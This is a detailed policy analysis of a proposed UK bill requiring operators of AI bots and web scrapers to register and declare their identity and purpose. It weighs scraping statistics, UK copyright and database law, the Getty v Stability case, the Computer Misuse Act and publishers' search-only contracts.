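The NMA also said that AI bot traffic rose by 300% in 2025 and traffic from AI agents by almost 8,000%. These figures come from two different companies. Akamai, which delivers web pages and sells security, reported the 300%, according to Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity*. OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance were the largest sources in the second half of the year, so Akamai could evidently name the companies behind much of the activity. Media sites received 13% of the AI bot traffic, compared with 48% for commerce sites. Publishers received 40% of the media share, or about 5% of the total.

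The larger figure is from *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) by HUMAN Security, which sells protection against fraud and bots. The report found that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew by 7,851% in a year, while all AI-driven traffic grew by 187%. Agents were still a tiny percentage of the total (*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, 2026). An increase from one request in a million to 80 in a million would also be almost 8,000%.

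TollBit's data are closer to the NMA's concerns because they come from publishers. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* (2026) reports TollBit's results for the first half of 2026, which cover 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. The European sites received about one AI scrape for every 33 human visits. DataDome, which sells bot blocking, told Digiday that some publishers had as many as one AI visit for every ten human visits.

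TollBit has a stake in these findings, because a publisher alarmed by them may become its customer. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* groups it with Cloudflare among companies that offer bot detection and blocking as well as content marketplaces. Fastly is a business partner too, and recommends charging for AI access in the same report that contains the 99% figure.

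TollBit also measures how often AI bots visit pages that robots.txt tells them to avoid. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put this at 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported 30% for the fourth quarter. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached banned pages on European sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026). These figures can't reliably be compared to show a trend, because TollBit had only about 400 partner sites in 2025, according to Buttle's *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites* (2025), and the latest figure covers one type of bot in one region.

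These percentages don't measure disguised scraping either. TollBit can count only the bots it identifies, and an operator can ignore robots.txt without disguising its bot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT-User.

Cloudflare compares the number of pages each company's crawlers read with the number of visitors the company sends back. Between July and September 2026, Google's crawlers read about 5 pages for every visitor, OpenAI's 309, Anthropic's 988 and Perplexity's 1,083, according to TechnologyChecker. Anthropic's ratio had been 5,143 in the previous quarter, and Search Engine Journal put it between 25,000 and 100,000 in the second half of 2025. TollBit, using a different method, found one visitor for every 179 AI bot visits to European publishers. The ratios vary widely, so the evidence that AI companies send few readers back is much firmer than any particular figure.

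A company could improve its Cloudflare ratio by hiding its crawler, because Cloudflare can count only the requests it recognises as that company's. Cloudflare's classification of crawlers by purpose is also uncertain. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in the Cloudflare blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Cloudflare later moved some crawling from its search category to training, and TechnologyChecker found that this change alone raised training's share for August from 40% to 48%.

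None of these companies publishes a count of undeclared AI scraping on UK news sites, which is the number the campaign most needs. The closest available figure is Cloudflare's disputed estimate of Perplexity's disguised requests, but it concerns one company and covers sites of every kind. Researchers could learn more by running the planted-facts test on a sample of real news sites, though this would show only which services used disguised visitors, not how many pages they had copied.

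### The $1bn market

The NMA and Hinds both say a black market in copied web content is worth more than $1bn. Tobitt attributed the figure to Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media consultant who, according to Digiday, brings publishing executives together twice a year. Goldstein took it from the market-research firm Mordor Intelligence for his report on the "scraper economy".

Mordor seems to have been estimating something much broader. PromptCloud, which sells scraping services, reports that Mordor valued the whole web scraping market at $1.03bn in 2024. Businesses pay scrapers to monitor competitors' prices, find sales leads and research markets, and much of that work has nothing to do with news or AI. The estimate also doesn't separate scrapers that hide from those that don't. It is of little use for measuring the scraping AI companies do themselves, because they don't need to buy the content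 from anyone.

Other firms' estimates vary widely. The Business Research Company's *Web Scraping Global Market Report* puts the market at $0.99bn in 2025, close to Mordor's figure. But *Global Web Scraping Software Market Research Report 2025* puts scraping software alone at $6.8bn in 2024. The $1bn figure is a plausible low estimate for commercial scraping in general, but it can't be used to estimate the value of news copied without permission.

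Goldstein's list of companies is more useful than the total. Digiday reports that it contains 21 sellers, including Exa, Bright Data and Brave, and more than 70 buyers, including IBM, Salesforce and PwC. The list is decent evidence that a resale trade exists, although it doesn't show that every seller uses disguised bots. Goldstein too is an advocate, who wants publishers to block these sellers and organise their own licensed market.

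### What bots cost publishers

The NMA says that bots can slow or crash a website much as a cyber attack would. Hinds makes a similar claim about online shops, but neither names a site or gives the cost of an outage. In a justification that Tobitt quotes, supporters of a New York state bill against disguised crawlers wrote that publishers must spend millions of dollars on bandwidth and security. They did not show how they reached that figure.

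Fastly has measured the load that bots place on servers, but not what it costs publishers. Its delivery network keeps copies of popular pages in a cache and fetches anything else from the publisher's own server, called the origin. In January 2026, bots made 47% of the requests that the cache could answer and 60% of those that went to the origin. Readers mostly want the same few new stories, while a crawler may request twenty years of council reports, which are unlikely to be in the cache. Requests to the origin cost more to serve, and about 51% of AI requests on Fastly's network went there, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI traffic on Fastly network grows 30% in five months* (2026).

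The 60% includes every kind of bot, so a publisher can't use it to work out how much of its bill is due to AI companies' bots, let alone undeclared ones. It would also need to know how much data those bots took and what it would have paid without them. The added cost depends on the publisher's hosting contract too. A local paper on a fixed monthly plan might pay nothing extra until crawling slowed its site and it had to buy a bigger plan.

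## What UK law already covers, and why publishers turned to transparency

UK law already gives publishers several ways to act against a bot that copies their articles. To see what each one can achieve, suppose an unknown bot copies 10,000 articles from our local paper over one week. It identifies itself as Chrome and sends its requests through household internet connections. A developer then uses the articles to train an AI model on computers in the United States. The paper can find some of the visits in its log but can't tell who made them.

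### Copyright

The obvious claim for a newspaper whose articles have been scraped is copyright infringement. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the paper would have to prove that it owns the articles and that somebody copied all or a substantial part of them in the UK without permission. Saving a page to a computer counts as copying. The paper normally owns what its staff reporters write, but a freelancer may have kept the rights to their work.

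Copyright covers the reporter's wording, not the facts. A bot that saves the whole swimming pool story has copied it, but an AI assistant that tells a resident in its own words that the council voted to close the pool may not have. The paper's claim over training would therefore concern the copies people made to build the model more than the model's later output.

The law makes an exception for text and data mining, which means using software to look for patterns in large amounts of text. People with lawful access to a work can copy it for this purpose, but only for non-commercial research. A linguist who downloads 10,000 council reports to study how officials write about closures is probably covered, and a website's terms can't stop her. A company building a commercial model isn't covered, and she can't give it her copies without permission. So whether copying is legal can depend on its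 purpose, which the newspaper's log doesn't record. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) notes that the UK has no equivalent of fair use, the flexible defence that AI developers rely on in American courts.

The paper then needs somebody to sue. English courts can order a third party mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a case from the 1970s. If the bot had come from a rented server, the paper could seek an order against the hosting company. But this bot used household connections, so an order against a broadband provider might only identify a family whose phone app had been relaying the traffic. Courts allow some claims against "persons unknown", but in a 2019 case about a hit-and-run driver, the Supreme Court held that a claimant generally can't sue somebody it can neither identify nor notify.

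Even if a former employee tells the paper who operated the bot, the paper still has to show that the copying happened in the UK, because UK copyright restricts only what people do there. If the bot saved the articles to a machine in Virginia, the copying and the training probably both took place in the US. The paper could sue in an American court, but it would face the fair use defence and American legal bills. It would be better off if the bot had first saved the articles in London, since making that copy would be a UK act whatever happened to it later. But the operator holds most of the evidence about where its machines were.

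### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images had the same problem even though it knew whom to sue. In January 2023 the photo-licensing company sued Stability AI, a London company, over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of Getty's pictures to train the model, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026).

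Getty argued its main copyright claims through the trial in June 2025, then abandoned them at the end. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the main reason was that Getty lacked evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in the UK. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later made sure that the court's order recorded that Getty had abandoned the claims. In a short High Court judgment that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she explained that nobody should be able to suggest that the court had decided them. The first big British case on AI and copyright therefore doesn't establish whether it is lawful to train a model in the UK on other people's work.

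Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies. It argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. If the court had agreed, publishers could have made the same claim against developers who trained their models abroad and then brought them into the UK. The judge rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She found that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not contain Getty's pictures, and held that using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy. Getty won only on trade marks, in findings that Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, call limited and historic.

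The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, calling the point new and important and one on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No ruling seems to have followed by early December. Popple and Acton expected the appeal to depend on the meaning of "infringing copy", and did not expect it to reconsider whether Stable Diffusion stores the pictures.

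Even a win for Getty might not help our local paper, because the ruling would apply only when somebody brings a model into the UK, for example by downloading it. A resident who asks her question of an assistant running on American servers hasn't imported anything, and the High Court treated such remote use differently from a download.

After the November ruling, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single AI company. In a statement printed by BusinessCloud, it blamed a lack of transparency requirements and urged governments, including the UK's, to set stronger rules. If Getty can't afford to do this often, a weekly paper can't afford it at all. But the case gives Hinds's bill only limited support, because Getty already knew who had its pictures. It lacked proof of what Stability had done in the UK, and a bot that identified its operator and its training purpose would not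 have supplied that.

### Database right

Database right protects the effort of assembling information, whoever wrote it. It comes from EU law, and the UK kept it after Brexit. To rely on it, a newspaper would have to show that it had invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of its archive, and that somebody had extracted or reused a substantial part. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe the right.

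A newspaper may struggle with the investment test. In 2004 the EU's top court ruled, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that money spent on creating information doesn't count as money spent on obtaining it. On that reasoning, the cost of a reporter's evening at a council meeting might not count, while the cost of scanning and indexing forty years of back issues would. If the paper's archive holds 200,000 articles, it would also have to argue that the 5% the bot took is substantial.

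The newspaper would face the same difficulties over the unknown operator and the American computers. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty's database claim fell with its training claims because it depended on the same acts. The database right may be more useful against retrieval. The EU court held in 2012 that a company sending data from a foreign server to customers it has targeted can be reusing the database in the customers' country. The same reasoning might apply to an AI service that passed large parts of an archive to British users, if its operator could be identified and located.

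### The Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is a criminal law written with hackers in mind. To prove its basic offence, a prosecutor must show that someone made a computer do something in order to access data, without authority and knowing they had none. Lack of authority is hard to prove for a newspaper's free pages, because the paper's website sends them to anyone who requests them.

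A newspaper could argue that it withdraws its permission when it bans bots in robots.txt. Its argument would be stronger against an operator whose bot it had blocked by name and who then came back disguised as Chrome, and stronger still against someone who had bypassed a password. English courts don't appear to have settled where authorised access ends, and Ungovr's *United Kingdom*, an entry in an unofficial index of crawler law, describes the test as "unsettled".

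This Act is harder for foreign operators to escape than copyright law. It can apply to somebody abroad if the computer holding the data is in the UK, though our paper's hosting company may keep the website in Dublin. Police can also trace people in ways a newspaper can't. But the Act doesn't let a victim sue for money. The paper would have to persuade the police to investigate the copying of 10,000 articles, or pay for a private prosecution, and a conviction would not bring it a licence fee.

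A second offence in the Act covers people who intentionally or recklessly impair a computer through an unauthorised act. This is closer to what happened to Candr Media's site Trusted Reviews. It went offline on 16 August 2025 after AI bots scraped it 1.6 million times in a day, according to PPC Land's *UK publishers bill AI scrapers £500 per article using county courts* (2026). Candr's Chris Dicker told Ponsford that the requests came from OpenAI, that they ignored a ban in robots.txt, and that Candr then heard its hosting costs would have to rise.

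A 2006 High Court case offers a partial precedent. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the court held that a company's general willingness to receive email did not extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could make the same argument about requests for web pages, but would have to prove that the operator intended the disruption or was reckless about it. The bot in our example would fall far short of this offence, because ten thousand articles in a week is about one a minute.

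### Sending an invoice

On 15 June 2026, two days before Hinds presented his bill, an advocacy group called the Movement for an Open Web launched the search-only contracts that 31 UK websites, including Trusted Reviews, had already adopted. A publisher links to the contract from its robots.txt file, its terms of use or the foot of its pages. The contract permits search indexing and non-commercial reading by people. Anyone who wants to use the content in other ways must agree a deal or pay a fee.

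*Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes how a publisher should be able to claim payment. The publisher questions a chatbot until it has evidence that the AI company took its work, then sends the company an invoice. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher pays about £50 to start a claim online and takes it to a county court, where people with small claims usually represent themselves. If the company ignores a judgment against it, the publisher can send in bailiffs.

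A claim in contract has several advantages over one in copyright. The publisher doesn't have to show that anyone copied protected wording, so an AI company can't defend itself by arguing that facts are free to use. The publisher claims a fixed debt, so it doesn't have to prove its losses. It also doesn't matter where the developer trains its model, because the fee becomes due when the bot visits. Tim Cowen, a lawyer who co-founded the Movement for an Open Web, said in the PPA's *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches ‘Search only Contract’ over AI Harvesting* that this avoids "copyright and IP law". The PPA, the trade body for magazine and specialist publishers, supported the contract a little less enthusiastically, as "an interesting approach".

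Press reports give the usual price as £500 per article, but the terms one site has published would charge a heavy scraper much less. Helicopter Investor's *Search Only Terms Contract* charges £500 for each "Access Event", which lasts for 24 hours from the visitor's first request, however many pages the visitor takes. The website's own terms can set a different amount. If our local paper billed the unknown bot by the article, it would ask for £5 million. Under Helicopter Investor's wording, it would ask for £3,500 for seven days of scraping. The paper could use the small claims procedure for the smaller claim, because the limit is £10,000. It would need lawyers for the larger one, and if it lost, it could have to pay the other side's legal costs too.

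The main legal doubt is whether the operator has agreed to anything. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the law firm Cripps, explains that online terms bind a customer only if the seller did enough to draw attention to them beforehand. Supporters of the contract say an AI company accepts it by visiting the site. People can accept terms by their conduct. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who overstayed in a car park where large signs set out the rules. But a link at the foot of a page is much less visible than a large sign, and a bot may never request the page containing the terms.

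English courts also expect more notice when a term is harsh. In 1987 a picture library asked the Court of Appeal to enforce a charge of £5 a day for each photograph a customer returned late. The court refused because the library hadn't done enough to point out such an unusual fee, and allowed it only a reasonable sum. A charge of £500 for opening a web page would surely need at least as much warning. Website owners in the United States have similar trouble. Atkinson (2025) says in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that their terms against scraping are only loosely enforced, partly because it's unclear when they are enforceable.

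A publisher could deal with much of this by sending the contract to a company it has identified and waiting for the company's bots to return, but it can't do this when a bot identifies itself as Chrome and its operator is unknown.

The fee may also be too large to enforce. Courts won't enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Helicopter Investor's version seems to have been drafted with this rule in mind. It charges every visitor £500 and then waives the fee for ordinary readers and search engines, which makes the £500 look like a price rather than a penalty. A judge might still treat it as a penalty, since in practice only visitors who break the conditions would receive a bill.

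The experiment with planted facts suggests that scraping is harder to prove than the Movement for an Open Web says, which is that a publisher can easily do it by questioning a chatbot. A chatbot that knows about the pool vote may have got it from another company's search engine, or from a scraper that sold the text on. The contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that bought the text elsewhere can say that it never visited the site. Helicopter Investor's version tries to get round this by presuming unlicensed access whenever a marker from the site appears in an AI system's output, unless the company proves otherwise. But that clause doesn't bind a company that never accepted the contract.

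The county court route also depends on the defendant having a British address. The online claims service accepts only defendants in England and Wales. Bailiffs can take only what the debtor owns, and an American company that runs a bot may be legally separate from the British subsidiary that leases the office.

Helicopter Investor's version also requires a visitor, on written request, to explain how it copied and used the site's content, and lets the owner demand training datasets and logs. Publishers had been asking Parliament for a similar disclosure duty. As a private arrangement, it works only if the publisher already knows where to send the request.

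The contracts have produced little so far. Three days after the launch, Dicker had a record of the bots that ignored his notice, and he could have sent thousands of invoices, but he told Ponsford he hadn't decided whether to. Bots were still making about 200,000 visits a day. No court appears to have ruled on the contracts by early December 2026. According to PPC Land, the AI companies can pay, negotiate, fight the contracts in court or ignore the invoices. Ignoring them will cost nothing until a publisher wins a case.

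Competition law had a quicker effect, but only on one company. In early June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search answers, and forbade it from demoting publishers that opt out. The order addresses part of the problem of crawlers that serve both search and AI. The regulator could act because everyone knew Google ran Googlebot, and because it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search in October 2025.

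### The fight over copyright reform

While publishers were finding these limits, ministers were considering loosening copyright. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025 they consulted on four options: leaving the law alone, always requiring developers to get a licence, creating a broad exception for data mining, or creating an exception that rights holders could opt out of, with some transparency measures. Under the last option, which the government preferred, a developer in Britain could have trained a commercial model on our paper's archive unless the paper had objected in advance.

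AI developers had a serious case for a broad copyright exception. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out much of it. Leading models need billions of pieces of text and other material, so negotiating with each owner would be impractical. In the United States, the EU and Japan, developers can train on publicly available work without a licence under certain conditions, or at least argue that they can. A strict British rule may therefore push training abroad and earn British publishers nothing, as Getty found. Developers could also argue that their models learn facts and patterns, which copyright has never protected. Others told the government that an exception would help universities, scientists and businesses outside the technology industry. Some in the AI and research sectors thought even the opt-out would leave Britain with tighter rules than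 its competitors.

The publishers replied that AI companies would be taking their work for nothing to compete with them. They also said an opt-out would not work in practice, a claim that the evidence on bots supports well. A newspaper that opts out through robots.txt relies on bot operators to obey it, and can do little about the copies they already hold. An exception would also weaken the newspaper's bargaining position, since a developer has less reason to buy what it may lawfully take.

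Neither side could show how much difference the law would make. The government concluded that it could not be sure whether reform would bring significant AI investment to the UK. It was also unsure how a broad exception would affect the licensing market, because most training would probably happen in countries with looser rules anyway.

The publishers were much better at campaigning. On the day the consultation closed, national newspapers devoted their front pages to the slogan "Make It Fair", in a campaign led by the NMA. The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online survey and the rest by email. Most came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. The total is good evidence of how strongly those industries felt, but not of what others thought.

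Peers had meanwhile tried another route to transparency, amending the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other things. In January 2025, the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron led the House of Lords in adding several clauses on AI and copyright. One would have required crawler operators to disclose each crawler's name, the company responsible for it, its purpose and who received the data. Another was meant to make AI developers comply with UK copyright law wherever they trained their models.

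MPs took the clauses out. The Lords then sent back a series of narrower amendments about revealing which copyright works developers had used, and the Commons rejected those as well. Ministers said they did not want to legislate for one part of the problem before they had worked through the consultation. The peers gave way in June 2025. In return, the Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, calls the report part of a compromise over transparency. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the government published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

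In the report, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said it "no longer has a preferred option" (Ponsford, 2026, *UK Government backs down on plan to weaken copyright*). The government didn't adopt compulsory licensing, which publishers preferred, but promised to gather more evidence and leave copyright law alone until it was confident that a reform would work. A narrower exception remained possible. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions one for commercial science and research, perhaps with payment to rights holders. Owen Meredith, then the NMA's chief executive, welcomed the retreat but warned that such an exception could be even more harmful.

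The publishers had stopped a change they feared but had gained nothing they could use against a scraper. A developer who trained a commercial model in Britain without licences still ran a legal risk of unknown size, while one who trained abroad was still largely beyond the reach of UK law. No law required anyone to tell our local paper who had taken its 10,000 articles.

### Why a disclosure rule looked easier

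Parliament could require bots to identify themselves without deciding whether AI training needs a licence, a question the government had just given up on. The duty would also apply to the visit to a British website, so where someone later trains a model would matter less than it does under copyright law.

The government had already agreed, in its March report, that more openness about training data would help rights holders assert their rights. It also reported that many people in the creative industries preferred transparency rules that would let them strike their own deals over direct government intervention in the licensing market. Technology companies supported transparency too, but wanted high-level commitments led by the industry.

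A truthful declaration would help a newspaper most under contract law. The newspaper could send its terms to the operator, which could then no longer say it hadn't seen them. In a copyright claim, the newspaper would know whom to sue and would have a statement of purpose, making it harder for a commercial scraper to pass itself off later as a researcher. The newspaper would still have to prove where the copying took place.

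However, there was less agreement over transparency than there appeared to be. The government's report mostly dealt with what developers put into their models, rather than who visits a website. A developer could identify every bot it runs and still keep its training data secret, or buy the data from somebody else. Technology companies that favour voluntary commitments may also still oppose a law.

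MPs had also removed a very similar duty a year earlier. Kidron's clause on crawlers required disclosure of their names, the companies behind them and their purposes. It also covered who received the data, which the public description of Hinds's bill does not mention. By June 2026 ministers could no longer say they had to finish the consultation first, but the March report had given them another reason to wait. It proposed that the government work with industry on voluntary best practice before deciding whether to legislate.

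## What the bill would require of bot operators

Hinds does not appear to have published the text of his bill by early December 2026. The bill's official web page, UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026), carried only a title and description in June, and Wiggin still described the bill as unpublished later. This isn't unusual, because MPs who win a place in the yearly ballot for private members' bills only have to supply a short title and a long title at first. Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* warns that the full text may not exist yet.

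There are therefore no clauses to examine. The available evidence is the long title (a formal sentence stating what a bill is about) and several descriptions from Hinds, the NMA and the trade press, and these sources don't quite match.

### The long title and the campaign's descriptions

The bill's long title provides for "the registration of operators of specified automated online software" and for duties on those operators "with regard to the functions of that software", in particular accessing online material that someone else has published. That last phrase would not cover a newspaper's bot that checks the newspaper's own site for broken links.

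The long title doesn't mention AI, copying, UK websites or a declaration of purpose. The bill could still cover all of them, because a long title only sets the limits within which the clauses must fit, and drafters tend to leave themselves room. This one also leaves room for rules that Hinds says he doesn't want. He wrote in The House that his proposal "doesn't even tell the bots what to do", but a duty about a bot's functions could require it to obey robots.txt or wait 30 seconds between pages, for example. Hinds, or a government that took over his bill, could write such a rule without going beyond the title.

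The campaign's descriptions say more about the duty to disclose, but they have changed over time.

| Description | Which bots | What the operator would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| NMA, June (InPublishing) | Those that "systematically access and copy content from UK websites" | Its identity and purpose |
| Hinds, August (The House) | Those that access and copy content from a website | Who it is and what it intends to do with the content |
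| Press Gazette, October (Tobitt) | Those that access UK websites | Who it is, how to contact it and why it plans to use the content |

Hinds and Press Gazette both leave out "systematically", and Press Gazette also leaves out copying. They may have been summarising, but each of those words could determine whether the law applies to a particular bot. The contact details are a useful addition because a publisher needs an address to send a company a price list or a complaint, though it can block the company knowing only its name.

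None of the three descriptions mentions a register or suggests that an operator would have to wait for the publisher's permission. On the information available, an operator whose bot identified itself could copy a page without permission and still comply with the bill.

### How a register and a declaration would work

A company would register once, or perhaps once a year, by giving an official body its name, its contact details and a list of its bots. It would also make a declaration every time one of those bots visited a website, presumably in the request for the page.

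If there were only a register, our local paper could look up ExampleAIBot when it requested the swimming pool story and find out whom to email. But if the operator had registered the bot for search, training and retrieval, the paper wouldn't know which of them this visit was for. The register also wouldn't help the paper identify a bot that called itself Chrome.

If the bill required only a declaration, a request might name the operator as Sunshine Data Ltd and give an email address and the purpose "research". The newspaper could set its server to admit researchers and refuse anyone collecting text for training, so the server could act on the declaration at once. But nobody would have checked that Sunshine Data exists, and the newspaper might not discover that it doesn't until its first email to the company bounced.

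The two would work better together. The official body could give each operator a number, which its bots would have to include in every request along with the purpose of the visit. The newspaper's server would check the number against a copy of the register. An impostor could use another operator's number as easily as some now use Googlebot's name, so the register would also need to list each operator's internet addresses or the public key it uses to sign requests. The paper would then know which company had sent the bot, but would still have to take the company's word for the bot's purpose.

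A register's reliability depends on how well its entries are checked. Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies, accepted directors' names with very little checking for many years and began to require proof of identity only in November 2025. The bot register would add little to an unchecked declaration if it accepted whatever operators entered. Proper checks would cost money, and no public description of the bill covers who would pay.

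A declaration also needs an agreed set of purposes. Brown notes that the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, the bill before the US Congress, mentions text and data mining, search indexing, training, fine-tuning and retrieval, among other uses. It would require operators to disclose these uses when they request access, in a format the website can read. Press Gazette's account of Hinds's bill gives search indexing and AI training as examples. If an operator could declare a purpose as vague as "AI" or "improving our services", a newspaper that objects to retrieval but would sell its archive for training would learn almost nothing.

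Declarations could also help policymakers. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that knowing the extent of unauthorised scraping would help publishers and AI developers, and would help the government gather the evidence it says it needs. Declarations would provide some of that evidence for the bots that complied, and would make the remaining undeclared traffic a little easier to study.

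### Four bots visit the local paper

The first visitor is a search engine's crawler, which collects pages for search results and for training AI models. It copies pages systematically, so the duty would apply under any of the descriptions. The operator could comply by giving its name and both purposes, if the bill's text allows it to declare several purposes for a single visit. The paper would then face the same all-or-nothing choice it has now. It would gain much more from a rule that operators must send a separate bot for each purpose, or must let a website accept one use and decline another. But the press release that Wiggin quotes said the bill would not determine how automated software may use data, so such a rule seems unlikely.

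Scrapers that resell what they copy are clearly one of Hinds's targets. He complained in The House that website owners cannot tell when a bot belongs to a data reseller. Such a scraper would have to give its name and state its purpose, which, if stated honestly, would be to sell the text. None of the descriptions of the bill include a requirement to name its customers, and it might not have any when it copies the story. Beeban Kidron's rejected 2025 amendment did cover the recipients of the data, so Hinds and the NMA could use it as a model.

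When a customer orders the scraping in advance, whether it has a duty of its own depends on the definition of "operator". In ordinary English, the operator is the company running the software, which here is the scraper. The American bill also applies to anyone who directs or causes a stealth bot's visit, and Brown points out that this could affect companies that hire others to collect data. Similar wording in Hinds's bill would stop an AI company from avoiding the duty by hiring a contractor, but it probably wouldn't cover a company that bought a ready-made collection of articles a year later.

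The third visitor comes from a university library that saves a copy of the paper's website every month for future historians. This too is systematic copying, and neither Hinds nor the NMA has announced an exemption for archives or other non-commercial work. The library would probably have to register and declare, unless its crawler is not "specified" software. If it is one of the six legal deposit libraries, which include the university libraries of Oxford and Cambridge, regulations made in 2013 already allow it to archive UK websites without asking each publisher. It would be odd if it also had to join a second official body's register to do so, and a short exemption would prevent this.

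It is less clear whether the bill would cover personal AI agents. Suppose a resident asks her agent about the pool, and it opens the one story and tells her what the council decided. The NMA's word "systematically" seems to exclude a single visit like this, but the agent's developer may make a million such visits a day for its users, which together look systematic. Press Gazette's description would include the visit either way, because it applies to any bot that accesses a UK website. Hinds presumably wants to include it too, since he complained in The House about bots that copy journalism for AI assistants "the moment a user asks a question". If "systematically" excluded these visits, the bill would not cover the use that costs local papers most.

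It is also unclear who operates a personal agent. If the agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer is the obvious operator. If it runs in a browser on the resident's laptop, the operator could be the resident. She would then have to register with an official body and give the newspaper her contact details before using the agent to ask about a swimming pool. Hinds surely doesn't intend that, and the bill could prevent it by placing the duty on the company that supplies the agent. The company could then declare that it was fetching a page for a user without naming her.

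American legislators have chosen to include AI agents. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* reports that the state's definition of a stealth crawler covers software that accesses a website in any way, including AI agents. The federal bill defines a bot about as broadly. Such definitions leave AI companies few loopholes, but on their own they could also cover an ordinary browser or a program that collects podcast episodes, so other parts of the law have to narrow them. Hinds would need similar limits if he borrowed the wording.

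### What the bill would still have to define

None of the public descriptions specifies who would keep the register. For comparison, UK Parliament's *Social Media Platforms (Ofcom Licensing) Bill [HL]*, another private member's bill, has a full text. It would require social media companies to get a licence from Ofcom, and it includes a definition of a social media platform, an application process and a ten-year limit on licences. Ofcom could attach conditions to a licence and refuse to renew it if the company broke them.

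Hinds's register could work in a similar way, with an official body deciding who may run a bot on British websites. That would be a much stronger power than his talk of basic transparency implies. The register could instead list everyone who fills in a form. This would be cheaper and less threatening to small operators, but a dishonest scraper could register and then use its entry to appear respectable. Ofcom or the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, could plausibly run either kind.

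"Specified" may be the most important word in the long title, because it limits the register to certain kinds of software. The bill could list those kinds itself or let a minister list them later in regulations. Regulations would be easier to update as the technology changed, but MPs would vote on the bill without knowing who would have to register.

Whoever writes the list will need a test for what goes on it. The list could specify software by what it does, such as collecting text for AI, but operators could then avoid the register by describing their work differently. It could instead set a threshold, perhaps 10,000 pages a month, which would exempt most students and hobbyists. A large scraper could stay below the threshold by dividing its crawling among several companies, and a publisher whose log shows thousands of household connections would struggle to prove that one operator was behind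 them. A sensible law might combine the two tests and count related companies together.

The phrase "UK websites" is hard to define. A test based on .uk addresses would leave out The Guardian and The Times, which both use .com. A test based on server location would leave out a local British paper hosted in Dublin. The publisher's own location fits Hinds's aims best, but a crawler can't easily determine where a publisher is based. Less careful operators would say they hadn't realised a site was British, while a careful one would probably declare itself on every site, which would help foreign publishers too.

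The descriptions also don't deal with operators who change their minds. A company could copy the paper's archive in March, truthfully declare that it is building a search engine, and decide in September to train a model on the same files. In June, Hinds said operators must state "what you'll do with what you take", which sounds like a commitment. By August he was asking only what they "intend to do with it", and the company's declaration in March would have met that requirement.

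The bill could require the company to tell publishers about the new use, or at least update its entry in the register. An update would be easier, because the company may have copied pages from millions of websites and have no contact details for most of them. But the paper would learn of the change only after losing its chance to refuse. To give the paper a real choice, the bill would have to hold companies to the purposes they declared. That would restrict how they use data, which the campaign's press release said the bill would not do. It also might not fit the long title, since the duties concern the functions of the software, and the crawler finished its work in March.

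### Objections about burden and anonymity

No technology trade body, open-web group or library organisation appears to have taken a public position on Hinds's bill by early December 2026. They may be waiting to see the bill's text. Tobitt reports that tech bosses as well as newspaper bosses signed the October letter asking the Prime Minister to act, but they may not represent the wider industry. The objections that follow come mostly from the American debate, and not all of them apply equally well to Hinds's proposal.

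His supporters' one general reply is in the NMA's June announcement, which InPublishing ran. The NMA said that transparency "imposes little burden on bot operators" and that some responsible operators already identify their bots and the purpose of each.

This is a good answer for small operators, as far as the declaration goes. A charity volunteer whose script checks twenty councils' planning pages every morning could add her name, an email address and a short explanation to its user agent in five minutes. Registering could be more trouble, because she might have to fill in a form, keep it up to date and pay a fee. Most British organisations that handle personal data already pay the ICO a yearly fee, which started at £52 in 2025. A company would hardly notice that sum, but a volunteer might give up the script. The big companies that already name their bots do so voluntarily and in their own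 format, so their example is little guide to the money and effort a compulsory register would require of her.

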